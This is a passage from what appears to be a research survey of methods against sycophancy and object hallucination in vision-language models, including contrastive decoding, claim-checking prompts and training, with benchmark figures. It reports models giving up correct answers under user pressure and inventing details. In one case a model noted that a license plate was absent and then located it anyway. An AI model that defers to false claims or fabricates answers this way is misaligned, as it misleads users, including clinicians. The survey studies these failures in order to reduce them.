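Multi-Modal Mutual Information Decoding (M3ID) works on the model's output instead of its attention. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, found that LLaVA's predictions with and without the image grew more alike as a caption got longer, while invented objects became more frequent. They treat the ordinary score of each token, z, as a blend of an ideal score z*, which makes full use of the image, and the score without the image, z₀:

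z = γz* + (1 − γ)z₀, with γ = e^(−rt).

Here t is the token's position and r is the rate at which the image's influence fades. Solving for the ideal score gives

z* = z + αₜ(z − z₀), with αₜ = e^(rt) − 1.

M3ID uses the usual contrastive formula, but removes the image from the reference branch and increases the contrast weight with each token. At r = 0.02, the weight is about 0.2 at the tenth token, 1 at the 35th and 6.4 at the hundredth. M3ID skips the correction when the model's top token is already probable enough (at least 30% in the main captioning setup), because words such as "of" are easy to predict without an image.

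M3ID lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 17.5% to 13.8% for LLaVA-7B and from 18.5% to 13.2% for the 13B model. With stronger correction (r = 0.1), captions mentioned only 45.5% of the objects in the picture, compared with 53.5% for ordinary decoding. If a man is walking a dog on a leash, the word "leash" already makes a person likely, so subtracting the text's influence can remove the man from the caption. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem with ambiguous images, where suppressing what the text suggests can also remove a useful inference.

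On POPE, the yes/no test of object presence, the 13B model's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 77.5%, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 83.7% to 61.8%. These figures imply that it answered "yes" for 34% of absent objects, down from 70%, and for 89% of present ones, down from 97.5%. Because the model had been saying "yes" far too often, a constant bias towards "no" could account for some of the gain, just as a bias towards "yes" explains much of the gain from visual contrastive decoding.

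Favero and colleagues didn't test false claims by users, but the formula suggests how M3ID might handle them. Suppose the image makes the logit of "three" higher than that of "two" by e, and a user's suggestion of "two" adds 3 to the logit of "two". Without the image, the suggestion might add 3.5, with no other preference between the answers. The lead of "three" is then e − 3 with ordinary decoding and 2(e − 3) + 3.5 with a contrast weight of 1. The model keeps "three" if e exceeds 3 with ordinary decoding, or 1.25 with M3ID.

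M3ID would help the model resist a false claim when the image evidence is fairly strong, while still letting it accept a correction when it is unsure what the image shows. This would improve the discrimination gap if the model is usually unsure when it misreads an image, but confident misreadings would become harder to correct.

However, the confidence check could prevent any benefit. If e is 2, "two" leads by one logit and has a probability of about 73%, so a limit of 30% would switch the correction off. The same limit would switch it off for nearly every yes/no question, because the more likely answer usually has a probability of at least 50%, so the POPE tests presumably used a different setting.

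### Contrasting with an image-biased copy

Image-biased decoding (IBD) combines attention amplification with contrast. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *IBD*, run the model a second time with 2 added to the attention logit of every image token, which multiplies its unnormalized weight by about 7.4. If z comes from the ordinary run and ẑ from the image-biased run, the score of each token is

z + αI(ẑ − z).

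This method subtracts the ordinary run. Setting αI to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and setting it to 1 gives the image-biased run alone. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the image-biased run.

The factor I changes from token to token. Zhu and colleagues found that the contrast usually favoured the right word when it was a content word such as "plant", but often favoured a wrong one when the right word was a grammatical word such as "the". They therefore set I to the smaller of two Jensen–Shannon divergences. The first is between the ordinary and image-biased predictions. The second is between the ordinary model's final prediction and its prediction at layer 24, because predictions of grammatical words tend to settle in earlier layers. The divergences are tiny, so α is set to 15,000, and an I of 0.0001 gives a contrast weight of 1.5.

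IBD also uses the plausibility cutoff and a short learned prompt for the image-biased run. With IBD, 12.7% of LLaVA-1.5's captions included an invented object, compared with 20.6% with greedy decoding and 18.9% with visual contrastive decoding. Zhu and colleagues trained the prompt on captions from COCO, the image collection they also used for testing. Without the prompt, the share was 15.8%, so about three fifths of the improvement over greedy decoding remained. With the prompt but without the adaptive factor, it was 18.0%.

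Relying more on the image can also cause errors. LLaVA-1.5 was shown a photograph of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo playing table tennis and wrongly answered that he was a professional table tennis player. It answered correctly after Zhu and colleagues cropped out the racket.

IBD could also overcorrect for a user's claim. If "It looks like there are two" adds 3 to the logit of "two" in the ordinary run and 2 in the image-biased run, it adds 3 − αI after the contrast, where αI is the contrast weight. At a weight of 1.5, half the ordinary effect remains. Above 3, the claim lowers the logit of the answer it supports, even when the user is right. IBD's published tests measure the quality of image descriptions and contain no user claims.

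### Withholding answers that depend little on the image

The comparison between runs with and without visual information can also decide whether to give an answer at all. *To See or To Please* replaces each image with a black one and calculates

D = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / P′(w)],

where P gives the probabilities of the next token with the real image and P′ with the black one. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the real image gives "three" a probability of 0.9 and "two" 0.1, while the black one gives each 0.5, D is about 0.37. The score for a whole reply averages D over the 30% of positions where it is largest.

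A second score measures how much more probable statements such as "The image is completely black" become when the image is black. The current version of the study ranks 1,000 questions for each of nine models, using one or both scores depending on the type of failure they indicate. Each model then answers only the top half (50% coverage).

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy at 50% coverage, divergence only | Accuracy at 50% coverage, combined method |
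|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 78.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Mean of nine models | 71.3% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

A gain of 4.7 points is small for withholding half the answers, and on average about 333 of those 500 answers would have been right. The divergence scores predict correctness only weakly. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher divergence only 56% of the time.

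None of these questions includes a user claim. If a user's false hint determined the answer, the model would probably give the same answer with a black image, and the low divergence would flag it. But the model might also repeat a true hint with a black image, and the method would then withhold right answers along with wrong ones. Even when the method catches a false claim, it produces a refusal, so the user doesn't learn what the image shows.

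### Why more attention need not produce a correction

To correct a user, a model has to detect the relevant part of the image, compare it with the user's claim and state the conflict. Amplifying the image's influence mainly helps with detection. MM-SY and GaslightingBench score which answer option a model chooses, so they can't measure whether it states the conflict.

In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) separated the first step from the others using 258 photographs, each paired with an absent object that resembles one in the picture. One photograph shows a person holding a newspaper, and the question asks whether "the magazine" is in the upper or lower half. Ten models answering without written reasoning recognized the real object 97% of the time on average and said the look-alike was absent 76% of the time when asked directly. They rejected only 45% of the questions that assumed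 the look-alike was present, compared with 72% when the absent object was not chosen for its resemblance.

A lack of attention to the object doesn't seem to explain these failures. In 50 matched pairs of questions, attention per answer token to the real object's region was 17.4% higher under the false premise than under the direct question. More attention could even make matters worse here, because the models treated the newspaper as evidence of a magazine. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the image had no license plate, but instead of correcting the user, it decided it had to answer and placed the plate to the right of a street sign.

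Other studies found the same disconnect on questions without false premises. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details of altered logos and three-legged animals while its answers followed memorized knowledge. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often focus on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. However, highlighting that evidence improved accuracy, so making better use of the image can still help.

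Contrasting the model's output with a no-image run can make it more likely to state a correction. A reply that opens with "Actually" makes sense only if the image contradicts the user, so the word should be more likely with the image than without it. If its logit is 3.0 with the image and 0.5 without, a contrast weight of 1 raises it to 5.5. Contrasting with a neutral rewrite instead lowers the word's logit. But the no-image contrast helps only if the word is already a plausible opening for the model, and some models almost never object.

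In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) gave four models chest X-rays with mismatched reports and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model chose "contradicts". They then took the average difference between InternVL2-8B's internal states for mismatched and matched reports and added it to the model's states at seven strengths. "Inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but "contradicts" stayed at zero. Removing the "inconclusive" option produced "contradicts" answers in at most 3% of mismatched cases, compared with 1.3% of matched ones.

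Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the models are uncertain about the conflict, rather than detecting it and not reporting it. The researchers recommend keeping attention on the image high because it dropped when the report didn't match the image. But the drop was slight and distinguished matched from mismatched cases only a little better than chance. The researchers also didn't check whether the models could read these X-rays, and extra attention to an abnormality won't help a model that can't recognize it.

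## Prompts that make a model describe the image or check the claim

A prompt can instruct a model to compare the image with the user's claim and report any conflict. This needs no training or access to logits, so it also works with commercial models. Simple warnings recover only a small part of the accuracy lost to false claims. More elaborate prompts can recover more, but few tests show whether the model still accepts true claims.

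### Four designs and what each one changes

The examples below assume a picture of three footballers and a user who suggests that there are two.

| Design | Example | What the model can draw on when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "The user may be wrong, so rely on the picture." | Image, claim and warning |
| Description first | "Describe the players." The claim follows only after the model has replied. | Description and claim, sometimes with the image |
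| Draft and check | "Your draft says two. Compare it with the picture and correct it if necessary." | Image, claim and draft |
| Claim removal | The model receives only "How many footballers are there?" | Image and question |

The order of the text matters because each new word depends on everything before it. Let v be the image, q the question, c the user's claim and d a description. If the claim is in the prompt, the model draws its description from p(d | v, q, c), even with an instruction to describe the image first. The description comes from p(d | v, q) only if the model writes it before receiving the claim.

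With the probabilities from the earlier invented example, the hint would cut the share of descriptions that mention three players from 88% to 27%. An answer that repeats a description written with the hint present is no better than an answer given without a description, and the model has now also stated the false count itself.

### Warnings

The simplest warning only reminds the model to look at the image. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested such a reminder on 920 multiple-choice questions that all eleven of their models had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages supporting a wrong option through repetition, a seemingly logical argument, a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal. After one such message, the models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

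The researchers then added a sentence to the system prompt of four commercial models. It told them to examine the image carefully and make sure that the answer matched what they saw. The last column below gives the net gain as a share of the answers lost without the warning:

| Model | Accuracy after persuasion | With warning | Lost answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 36.0% | 12% |
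| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 89.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3% | 22.9% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 74.6% | 16% |

The warning worked best against repetition for three of the four models. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 16.9% to 33.2% against repetition, but only from 14.0% to 18.2% against logical arguments. Those arguments often misdescribe the image, for example by claiming that a flying bird has folded wings. A reminder to look at the image may do little after the user has described it falsely.

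Every claim in this test is false, so the gains could come from the model ignoring what users say. MM-SY's confidence prompt, for example, made LLaVA-1.5 reject more true claims as well as more false ones.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested defensive prompts on medical questions in *EchoBench*, a benchmark with 2,122 images and 90 prompts that imitate the mistaken opinions of patients, medical students and physicians. Without a defence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the user's wrong diagnosis on 46.0% of the questions and GPT-4.1 on 59.2%. These rates include questions that the models would have answered wrongly anyway.

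Yuan and colleagues report that negative prompting, which tells a model what to avoid, reduced sycophancy without lowering neutral accuracy. Prompts that included one or several examples did the same, and several examples worked best. However, stable neutral accuracy doesn't show that a warned model still accepts valid corrections. Even without a warning, models differ widely in how often they accept them. When a hint supplied the right answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected 96.0% of its mistakes, while GPT-4.1 corrected only 17.4%.

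### A checklist for the question

In 2024, Qian and colleagues tried a much longer instruction on MAD-Bench, their test of false premises. They added a paragraph telling the model to analyse the image and then compare it with the question point by point, checking the objects, their number, their description, the setting, anything ambiguous and the logic of the question. They also told the model to clarify or correct anything that didn't fit, whereas Zhang and colleagues, in their warning, asked only for an answer that fits the image.

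| Model | All questions, before | After | Counting questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-vision | 28.1% | 51.5% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 46.5% | 60.6% | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.7% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 45.2% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 | 18.7% | 82.3% | 31.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4V | 82.8% | 92.2% | 51.6% | 41.4% |

The overall gains are large, especially for MiniCPM, which went from resisting 18% of the questions about absent objects to 86%. The model could evidently already detect that these objects were missing, but it needed an instruction to use that ability.

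Counting got worse in four of the five models, even though the checklist includes verifying numbers. There were only 32 counting questions, so LLaVA-NeXT's 24-point drop amounts to seven or eight answers, and chance may explain the smaller changes. Still, the pattern fits a basic limit of such prompts, which is that they can't give a model the ability to count the windows in a picture. A count written after a false number may also end up closer to that number.

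Because MAD-Bench contains only false premises, part of the gain could come from a general readiness to object.

### Describing the image before reading the text

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* tests what happens when a model doesn't receive the text until it has described the image. The claim here is a sentence of accompanying text, such as a caption, and not a user's opinion. The proposed method, System-2 Visual Arbitration (S2VA), takes two calls:

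1. The model receives the image and the question without the text. It describes what it sees and rates its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. The model receives the question, the text and the description, but not the image. It should trust the description over conflicting text if the confidence is above 0.7. It may fall back on the text if the confidence is below 0.4 or if the description says that the evidence isn't visible.

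The researchers compared S2VA with other prompts on 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes, each accompanied by false text. GPT-5.1 had these accuracies:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image and text together, with priority for the image | 7.9% |
| Describe, then answer (two calls) | 11.8% |
| Describe, then answer (one call) | 24.5% |
| Draft, then check | 43.9% |
| Reason step by step, with a warning about the text | 48.1% |
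| Warning that the text may be fabricated | 48.5% |
| Ignore the text if it conflicts with the image | 57.3% |
| List what the image shows and what the text claims, then answer | 73.5% |
| S2VA | 84.2% |

The last prompt before S2VA achieves most of S2VA's improvement with a single call. It also instructs the model to report whether the image and the text conflict, which a user would need to know.

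But the benchmark makes it hard to tell how much of these gains comes from resisting false text, because it asks what is usual and scores answers by what the picture shows. For example, one question asks which utensil people typically use to eat soup. The picture shows a fork, so "fork" counts as right and "spoon" as wrong, although "spoon" is a sensible answer to the question as written. Without any text, GPT-5.1 scored only 26.3%. A prompt that only cancelled the effect of the false text should bring accuracy back to about that level.

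S2VA does much better, probably in large part because its second call includes an instruction to answer for this particular image rather than the typical case. Several of the better single-call prompts contain a similar phrase, but the two "describe, then answer" prompts don't.

The results with true text support the same conclusion. Given image and text together, five of the six models scored lower with true text than with false text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.1% with true text and 66.7% with false. True text is unlikely to mislead a model more than false text. But the prompt told models to give the image priority in a conflict, so false text may have led them to answer about the picture, while true text may have left them answering the general question.

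A comparison that keeps S2VA's second call and changes only the first is more informative. In one version the model writes its description after receiving the false text, and in the other before. The last column shows S2VA with true text:

| Model | Description written after the false text | Description written before it (S2VA) | S2VA with true text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7% | 84.2% | 79.4% |
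| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8% | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 75.6% | 80.0% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 79.9% | 67.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 64.0% | 58.8% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Hiding the false text while the model described the image helped five models, by 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and by 3.5 to 8.2 points for the other four. This is the best available evidence that a claim can distort a description. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the version that shows the text also tells the model that the text may contain important information and invites the model to use it. Showing the text without that encouragement might do less harm.

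A description can also fail without any outside influence. Qwen3-Instruct recognised a screwdriver and a rabbit-shaped tag when it received the image and text together. With S2VA, it answered that no tool was visible and that the tag was rectangular or square. The second call has no image, so it can't recover a detail that the description left out. The confidence rating doesn't seem to offer much protection either, since Claude's ratings were mostly high.

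S2VA's benefit also depends on which model wrote the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences, and GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the odd pictures. On the new sentences, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with image and text together and 85.0% with S2VA, but the other three models tested did better without S2VA. Kimi-K2.5, for instance, dropped from 88.0% to 72.0% with S2VA.

### Checking a draft

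Asking a model to check its draft answer helps only if the check doesn't repeat the draft's errors. Suppose a model misreads 20% of images. If its check were independent of its draft, both would be wrong in only 4% of cases. If the check relies on the same misreading, the model still gets 20% wrong and may express more confidence in the error.

The comparison of prompts for GPT-5.1 included a method with two calls, in which the first produced a draft answer. The second call received the image, the false text, the question and the draft, with an instruction to find any conflict and revise. Accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 48.5% for a single call with a warning. Both calls included the false text, so the check was not independent of it.

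Volcano, the self-feedback method, recovered less accuracy than contrasting the user's wording with a neutral rewrite. It checks answers in a loop. The model answers, writes a critique based on the image, revises its answer, and then chooses which version is better. The last step lets the model discard a harmful revision. But the same model performs every step with the user's claim still in the prompt, so a misperception or a bias towards the claim can affect all of them.

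### Filtering out the pressure

A model can also try to remove the claim within its own reply. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, do this with a prompt called VIPER. The model first acts as a content filter, summarising the image findings, medical facts and measurements and leaving out criticism, emotional appeals and other people's opinions. If a senior doctor has objected to a diagnosis, for example, the summary should keep the findings and omit the objection. The model then acts as a medical expert and has to cite the visual findings before it chooses an answer.

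The objection is still in the prompt while the model writes both parts. Xu and colleagues argue that models attend more to recent words, so the clean summary should outweigh the earlier pressure. They acknowledge that the filter can fail, because a model may omit or invent findings to agree with an apparent expert.

The benchmark contains 4,995 multiple-choice questions on which a tested model gave up a correct answer under pressure. The main measure is the resistance rate, the share of these lost answers that a prompt restores. Across 16 models, VIPER averaged 40.6%. Telling the model to act as a confident expert averaged about 36%, while step-by-step reasoning and a reminder to focus on the image each averaged about 25%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would also restore about 25%. The resistance rate doesn't count answers that a model kept under pressure but lost because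 of the new prompt.

VIPER's lead over the expert role depends on one doubtful figure. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has a resistance rate of 94.7% in the main results but averages 18.8% in the breakdown by type of pressure. With the lower figure, VIPER's average also drops to about 36%.

VIPER's success depended heavily on the kind of pressure. It restored 55.0% of the answers lost to warnings about consequences for patients and resources, but only 20.3% of those lost to an expert's rebuke. The figure was 17.7% when the user pointed to a specific wrong option, which is the pressure most like a leading hint. A filter can easily drop a remark about an anxious family, but a suggestion about what the image shows looks like evidence, so the model is more likely to carry it into the summary.

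Xu and colleagues attribute VIPER's success to attention. Average attention to the words that applied the pressure rose from 0.045 to 0.076 under pressure and fell to 0.052 with VIPER. But it fell almost as far with the reminder (0.053) and with step-by-step reasoning (0.054), which restored far fewer answers, so lower attention to those words can't explain VIPER's advantage.

### Starting again without the conversation

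*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* proposes discarding the user's message instead of filtering it, so that the message can't influence the model's new answers. In the paper's test, a model judges whether an image shows something morally wrong, and the user then disagrees. The method, Pressure-Blind Visual Arbitration (PBVA), uses the disagreement only as a signal to start again. The model gives five new answers without access to the earlier conversation. It answers a reworded question about the original image, then judges four altered copies, one slightly cropped, one mirrored, one slightly rotated and one with higher contrast. The majority answer replaces the first one if at least three of the new answers are valid and at least 60% of the valid ones agree.

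With five valid votes on a two-way question, one side always has at least three, or 60%, so the agreement rule can reject only a 2–2 split when four votes are valid. Altering the images also requires care in tasks other than moral judgement, because mirroring swaps left and right and cropping can remove an object the model is supposed to count.

The researchers compared PBVA with a prompt that keeps the disagreement in view. This prompt tells the model to rely on visual evidence and to reason about the action, intent and consequences before it judges. The table shows how often each model changed its answer after the user disagreed:

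| Image set | Model | No defence | Reasoning prompt | PBVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moralise | Qwen3-VL-2B | 27.0% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.2% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| | InternVL3.5-38B | 65.6% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| MM-MoralBench | Qwen3-VL-2B | 15.8% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.7% | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| | InternVL3.5-38B | 61.0% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

The test of the reasoning prompt was easier than real use, because the follow-up message that disagreed with the model also told it that disagreement without visual support should not affect its judgement. A real user is unlikely to add that. Even so, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on MM-MoralBench more than twice as often with the reasoning prompt as without it.

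These rates count changes in both directions, so a fall may also mean fewer valid corrections. On Moralise, InternVL3.5-38B without a defence changed 473 of its 771 right answers and corrected 356 of its 493 wrong ones, a correction rate of 72%. With PBVA, it changed only about 89 answers. Even if all of these were corrections, the correction rate would be only about 18%. After the user disagrees, the model still has more right answers with PBVA than without it, but this is because it rarely changes its answers, whether the user is right or wrong.

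### Cost and tests with true claims

The cheapest prompts add a sentence, while the most expensive require several new answers:

| Prompt | Extra cost | Claims in the test of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' warning | One sentence | False only |
| MAD-Bench checklist | Over 200 words of prompt and a longer reply | False only |
| Draft and check with GPT-5.1 | A second call | False only |
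| S2VA | A second call, about 1.5 times the waiting time | True, false and irrelevant |
| VIPER | A longer reply in the same call | Pressure against right answers only |
| Moral reasoning prompt | A longer reply | True and false, without separate rates |
| PBVA | Five calls in place of one | True and false, without separate rates |

Pi and colleagues' three-part prompt is one of the few others with results for both true and false claims. It made a model accept more of both.

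S2VA has the broadest test, a mixture of odd and ordinary images with true, false and irrelevant text. It raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 36.8% to 80.0% and improved three of the other four models with results, but Qwen3-Instruct's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.6%. Because the test includes true text, the gains in the other four models suggest that the method doesn't simply replace errors on false text with errors on true text.

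S2VA doesn't gain much from true text either. On the odd pictures, five of the six models scored slightly lower with true text than with false text, although true text should help a model that uses it to check its description. The method's rule may prevent this. If a model confidently describes two footballers and the user correctly says there are three, the model is instructed in the second call to trust its description, and without the image it can't tell that the user is right.

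## Whether the gains carry over to new kinds of false claim

Users make many more kinds of mistake than any training set covers. A model trained to reject claims about absent objects will also encounter wrong counts, objections to its answers and mistaken readings of X-rays. Few vision-language studies test a trained model on kinds of false claim that were not in its training data. Text-only studies have tested this more thoroughly, with mixed results.

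### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose a model has learned to reject hints about absent objects, such as "I think there is a dog" for a photograph without one. A test can depart from this training in four ways:

| Transfer to | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| New images | "I think there is a dog", with a different photograph that has no dog |
| New content | "It looks like there are two", with a photograph of three footballers |
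| New form | "What colour is the dog?", with a photograph that has no dog |
| New domain | "I think there is a fracture", with an X-ray that shows none |

New images are the easiest case for transfer, because a familiar response to familiar wording can be enough. New content and new domains also require different perception. A model may check a user's claim about the number of players in a picture and still fail because it can't count them, so a failure there could come from not checking the claim or from misreading the picture.

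Changing only the form of the false claim avoids this ambiguity. A test can use the same photograph, and the same dog that isn't in it, for a hint, a premise and pushback. What the model has to perceive then stays the same, while the wording and the place in the conversation change.

### What the training studies tested

The table classifies the main training studies by the false claims in their tests. It leaves out questions without a user claim, such as those in POPE.

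| Training | False claims in training | False claims in the widest test | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRV-Instruction | Absent objects, wrong attributes, wrong facts | The same three kinds | Individual questions |
| SESAME | Descriptions with one false element | The same | Individual questions |
| JBA | Thirteen subtypes of false premise | The same thirteen | Individual questions |
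| KoNA | False premises, mostly in compound questions | The same | Individual questions |
| Dang and colleagues' fine-tuning | Explicit and implicit hints | Both, plus implicit hints after training on explicit ones alone | Benchmarks and the form of the hint |
| SRT | Hints and pushback on eight collections | Hints and pushback on MME | Question sources |
| MM-SY fine-tuning and DPO | Pushback | Pushback on the benchmark's ten tasks | Individual questions |
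| HalluVL-DPO | Premises about absent objects | The same, including on CP-Bench | Benchmark |

JBA sorts its premises into thirteen subtypes, so a model could be trained on twelve and tested on the thirteenth. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li and colleagues report no such test and no results on an outside benchmark, and all their images come from one collection, Visual Genome. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the model's reasoning more adaptable to unseen examples. The gains of 3.4, 4.3 and 2.5 points on the perceptual, cognitive and reasoning levels don't show whether the model can handle new kinds of false premise, because training covered every level.

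SRT's test differs more from its training, since Pi and colleagues tested it on MME, whose questions come from outside the training collections. But the user's opinions were still hints and pushback much like those in training, so the results are evidence of transfer to new question sources but not to new forms of claim.

Only Dang and colleagues tested a form of claim that they had left out of training. They found that training on explicit hints did little to help the model resist implicit ones. Both kinds of hint push the model towards a wrong option on the same sort of question, so they differ less from each other than hints do from false premises.

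None of these studies appears to have trained a model on photographs and then tested it on false claims about medical scans.

### One absent object, two ways of asking

PVFH-Bench, the set of photographs paired with absent look-alike objects, isolates the effect of form in models without special training. It asks whether the look-alike is in the picture and, separately, where it is, which takes the object for granted. Wang and colleagues propose no remedy, but they compare five models with and without written reasoning, the feature that methods such as SRT try to put to use. These are the averages for the five models:

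| Question | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the look-alike in the picture? | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is it? (ordinary absent object) | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Where is it? (look-alike) | 60.9% | 40.2% |

With reasoning, the models were slightly better at recognising that the look-alike was absent when asked directly, but their rejection rate was 21 points lower when the question assumed it was present. A model can therefore improve on one form of question and get worse on another, even for the same object in the same image. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on questions that assumed the object was present involved objects they had correctly called absent when asked directly. Their most common mistake was treating the real object as evidence for the absent one. Raising the reasoning effort of Seed-2.0-Lite and Seed-2.0-Mini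 from minimal to high did not consistently improve results.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning in every case, because the versions of the two Qwen3-VL models with and without reasoning are trained separately. The benchmark also has no questions about where a present object is, so a model that rejected every question about an object's location would get a perfect score on the last two rows.

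The Antidote model with retuned settings had the opposite weakness. It was much better at rejecting false premises about absent objects than at saying those objects were absent when asked directly.

### Medical images

Two studies of medical images test models as released, without training them against false claims, so they can't directly measure whether the gains from such training carry over. They test two assumptions behind that transfer: that a model that uses the image better will defer less to the user, and that a model that resists one kind of pressure will also resist others.

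*To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) tested three general and three medical models on 1,151 questions about radiology and pathology images. When a model answered correctly, the user said that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or a set of medical guidelines supported a wrong answer. The models that hallucinated least were the most sycophantic. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best hallucination score on all three image collections, but it gave up every correct answer under every kind of pressure.

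They measured this trade-off with two scores that share an ingredient. The hallucination score compares the model's logits on a slightly blurred and a heavily blurred image and calculates the entropy of the combined prediction, which tends to be low for a confident model. The sycophancy score is

(1 / NP) Σ cᵢ × [1 if the model gave way, 0 if not],

where N is the number of correctly answered questions, P = 3 is the number of kinds of pressure, and cᵢ is the model's confidence in its original answer. A confident model will therefore tend to have a good hallucination score and a bad sycophancy score even if it gives way no more often than others. On one collection, VQA-RAD, MedGemma kept 2.7% of its answers under all three kinds of pressure and MedVLM-R1 kept 5.0%. Their sycophancy scores were much further apart, at 0.92 and 0.58, because their average confidence was 94% and 60%.

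Across the 18 combinations of model and collection, the rank correlation between the hallucination and sycophancy scores was −0.53. When the sycophancy score is replaced with the plain share of answers kept, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.35 between hallucination and resistance. The direction is the same, but chance could easily produce a correlation of that size with so few points. LLaVA-1.5 also doesn't fit the pattern, since it had the worst hallucination score on VQA-RAD and kept only 0.6% of its answers. The safer conclusion is that a model that uses the image accurately won't necessarily resist pressure.

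A model that resisted one kind of pressure didn't necessarily resist another. LLaVA-Med, a version of LLaVA trained on biomedical images, kept 22% to 37% of its answers when a senior radiologist disagreed, but only 3% to 5% when a panel did.

Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, changed the pushback more radically by attaching a document. They ran 19,200 conversations about 400 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD. In half the conversations, the user supported the objection with an image of a fabricated prescription whose "Diagnosis" field contained the wrong answer. Across conversations with and without a prescription, the four models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers when nothing in the prompt revealed that the documents were fake.

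The prescription had opposite effects on two models. It raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6% when the user simply insisted, and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 77.7% to 50.9% when the user cited specialists. A test that used only spoken objections would have missed both effects.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the document prompts Qwen3-VL-8B to re-examine the scan. Their evidence comes from questions that the model first answered wrongly. When the user endorsed the wrong answer, the model still switched to the right one in 70% of cases with the document, compared with 47% without it. But the user was wrong in every conversation, so a model that simply distrusted anyone who produced such a crude document would do equally well. Testing the model with a prescription that has the right diagnosis would distinguish between these explanations.

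A stated objection also did not reliably predict the final answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the prescription and kept its correct answer in 385 conversations, but abandoned that answer later in 77% of them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure was 11%. Teaching a model to write "the document does not change what the scan shows" may therefore not stop it from abandoning a correct answer later.

The two studies also show that measured rates depend heavily on the set-up. Qwen3-VL-8B kept none of its answers on VQA-RAD in the first study. In the second, on yes/no questions from the same collection, it kept between 22% and 51% through up to ten spoken objections. The studies differ in their questions, prompts and scoring, any of which could explain the gap. Under spoken pressure from specialists, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 77.8% of its answers, but only 47.3% when a statement that all documents were synthetic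 was added to the system prompt. The same statement raised the share that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned to an insistent user with a prescription from 89.4% to 99.6%.

### Text-only tests between hints and pushback

The most direct tests of transfer between forms of claim use text-only language models. Their results may not predict how vision-language models behave, because a text-only model checks a claim against its memory or a passage of text rather than an image.

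Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, trained models on pushback and tested them on wrong hints, and the reverse. Their own method, SMART, searches through many possible lines of reasoning and rewards each step that reduces uncertainty about the answer. The reward for step t is

H(answer | steps before t) − H(answer | steps up to t),

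where H is entropy. If a step moves the probabilities of two options from 50–50 to 90–10, the reward is about 0.37 nats. Moving them to 10–90 earns the same amount, so SMART adds a separate reward for a correct final answer.

Without training, Llama 2 7B answered 12.4% of questions correctly under pushback and 6.8% with a wrong hint. The training methods produced these accuracies:

| Method | Pushback, after training on pushback | Pushback, after training on hints | Hints, after training on hints | Hints, after training on pushback |
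|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing selected attention heads | 30.7% | – | – | 9.3% |
| Fine-tuning on disagreement | – | 8.2% | 20.1% | – |
| GRPO | 36.6% | 18.9% | 28.0% | 14.2% |
| SMART | 51.6% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 35.2% |

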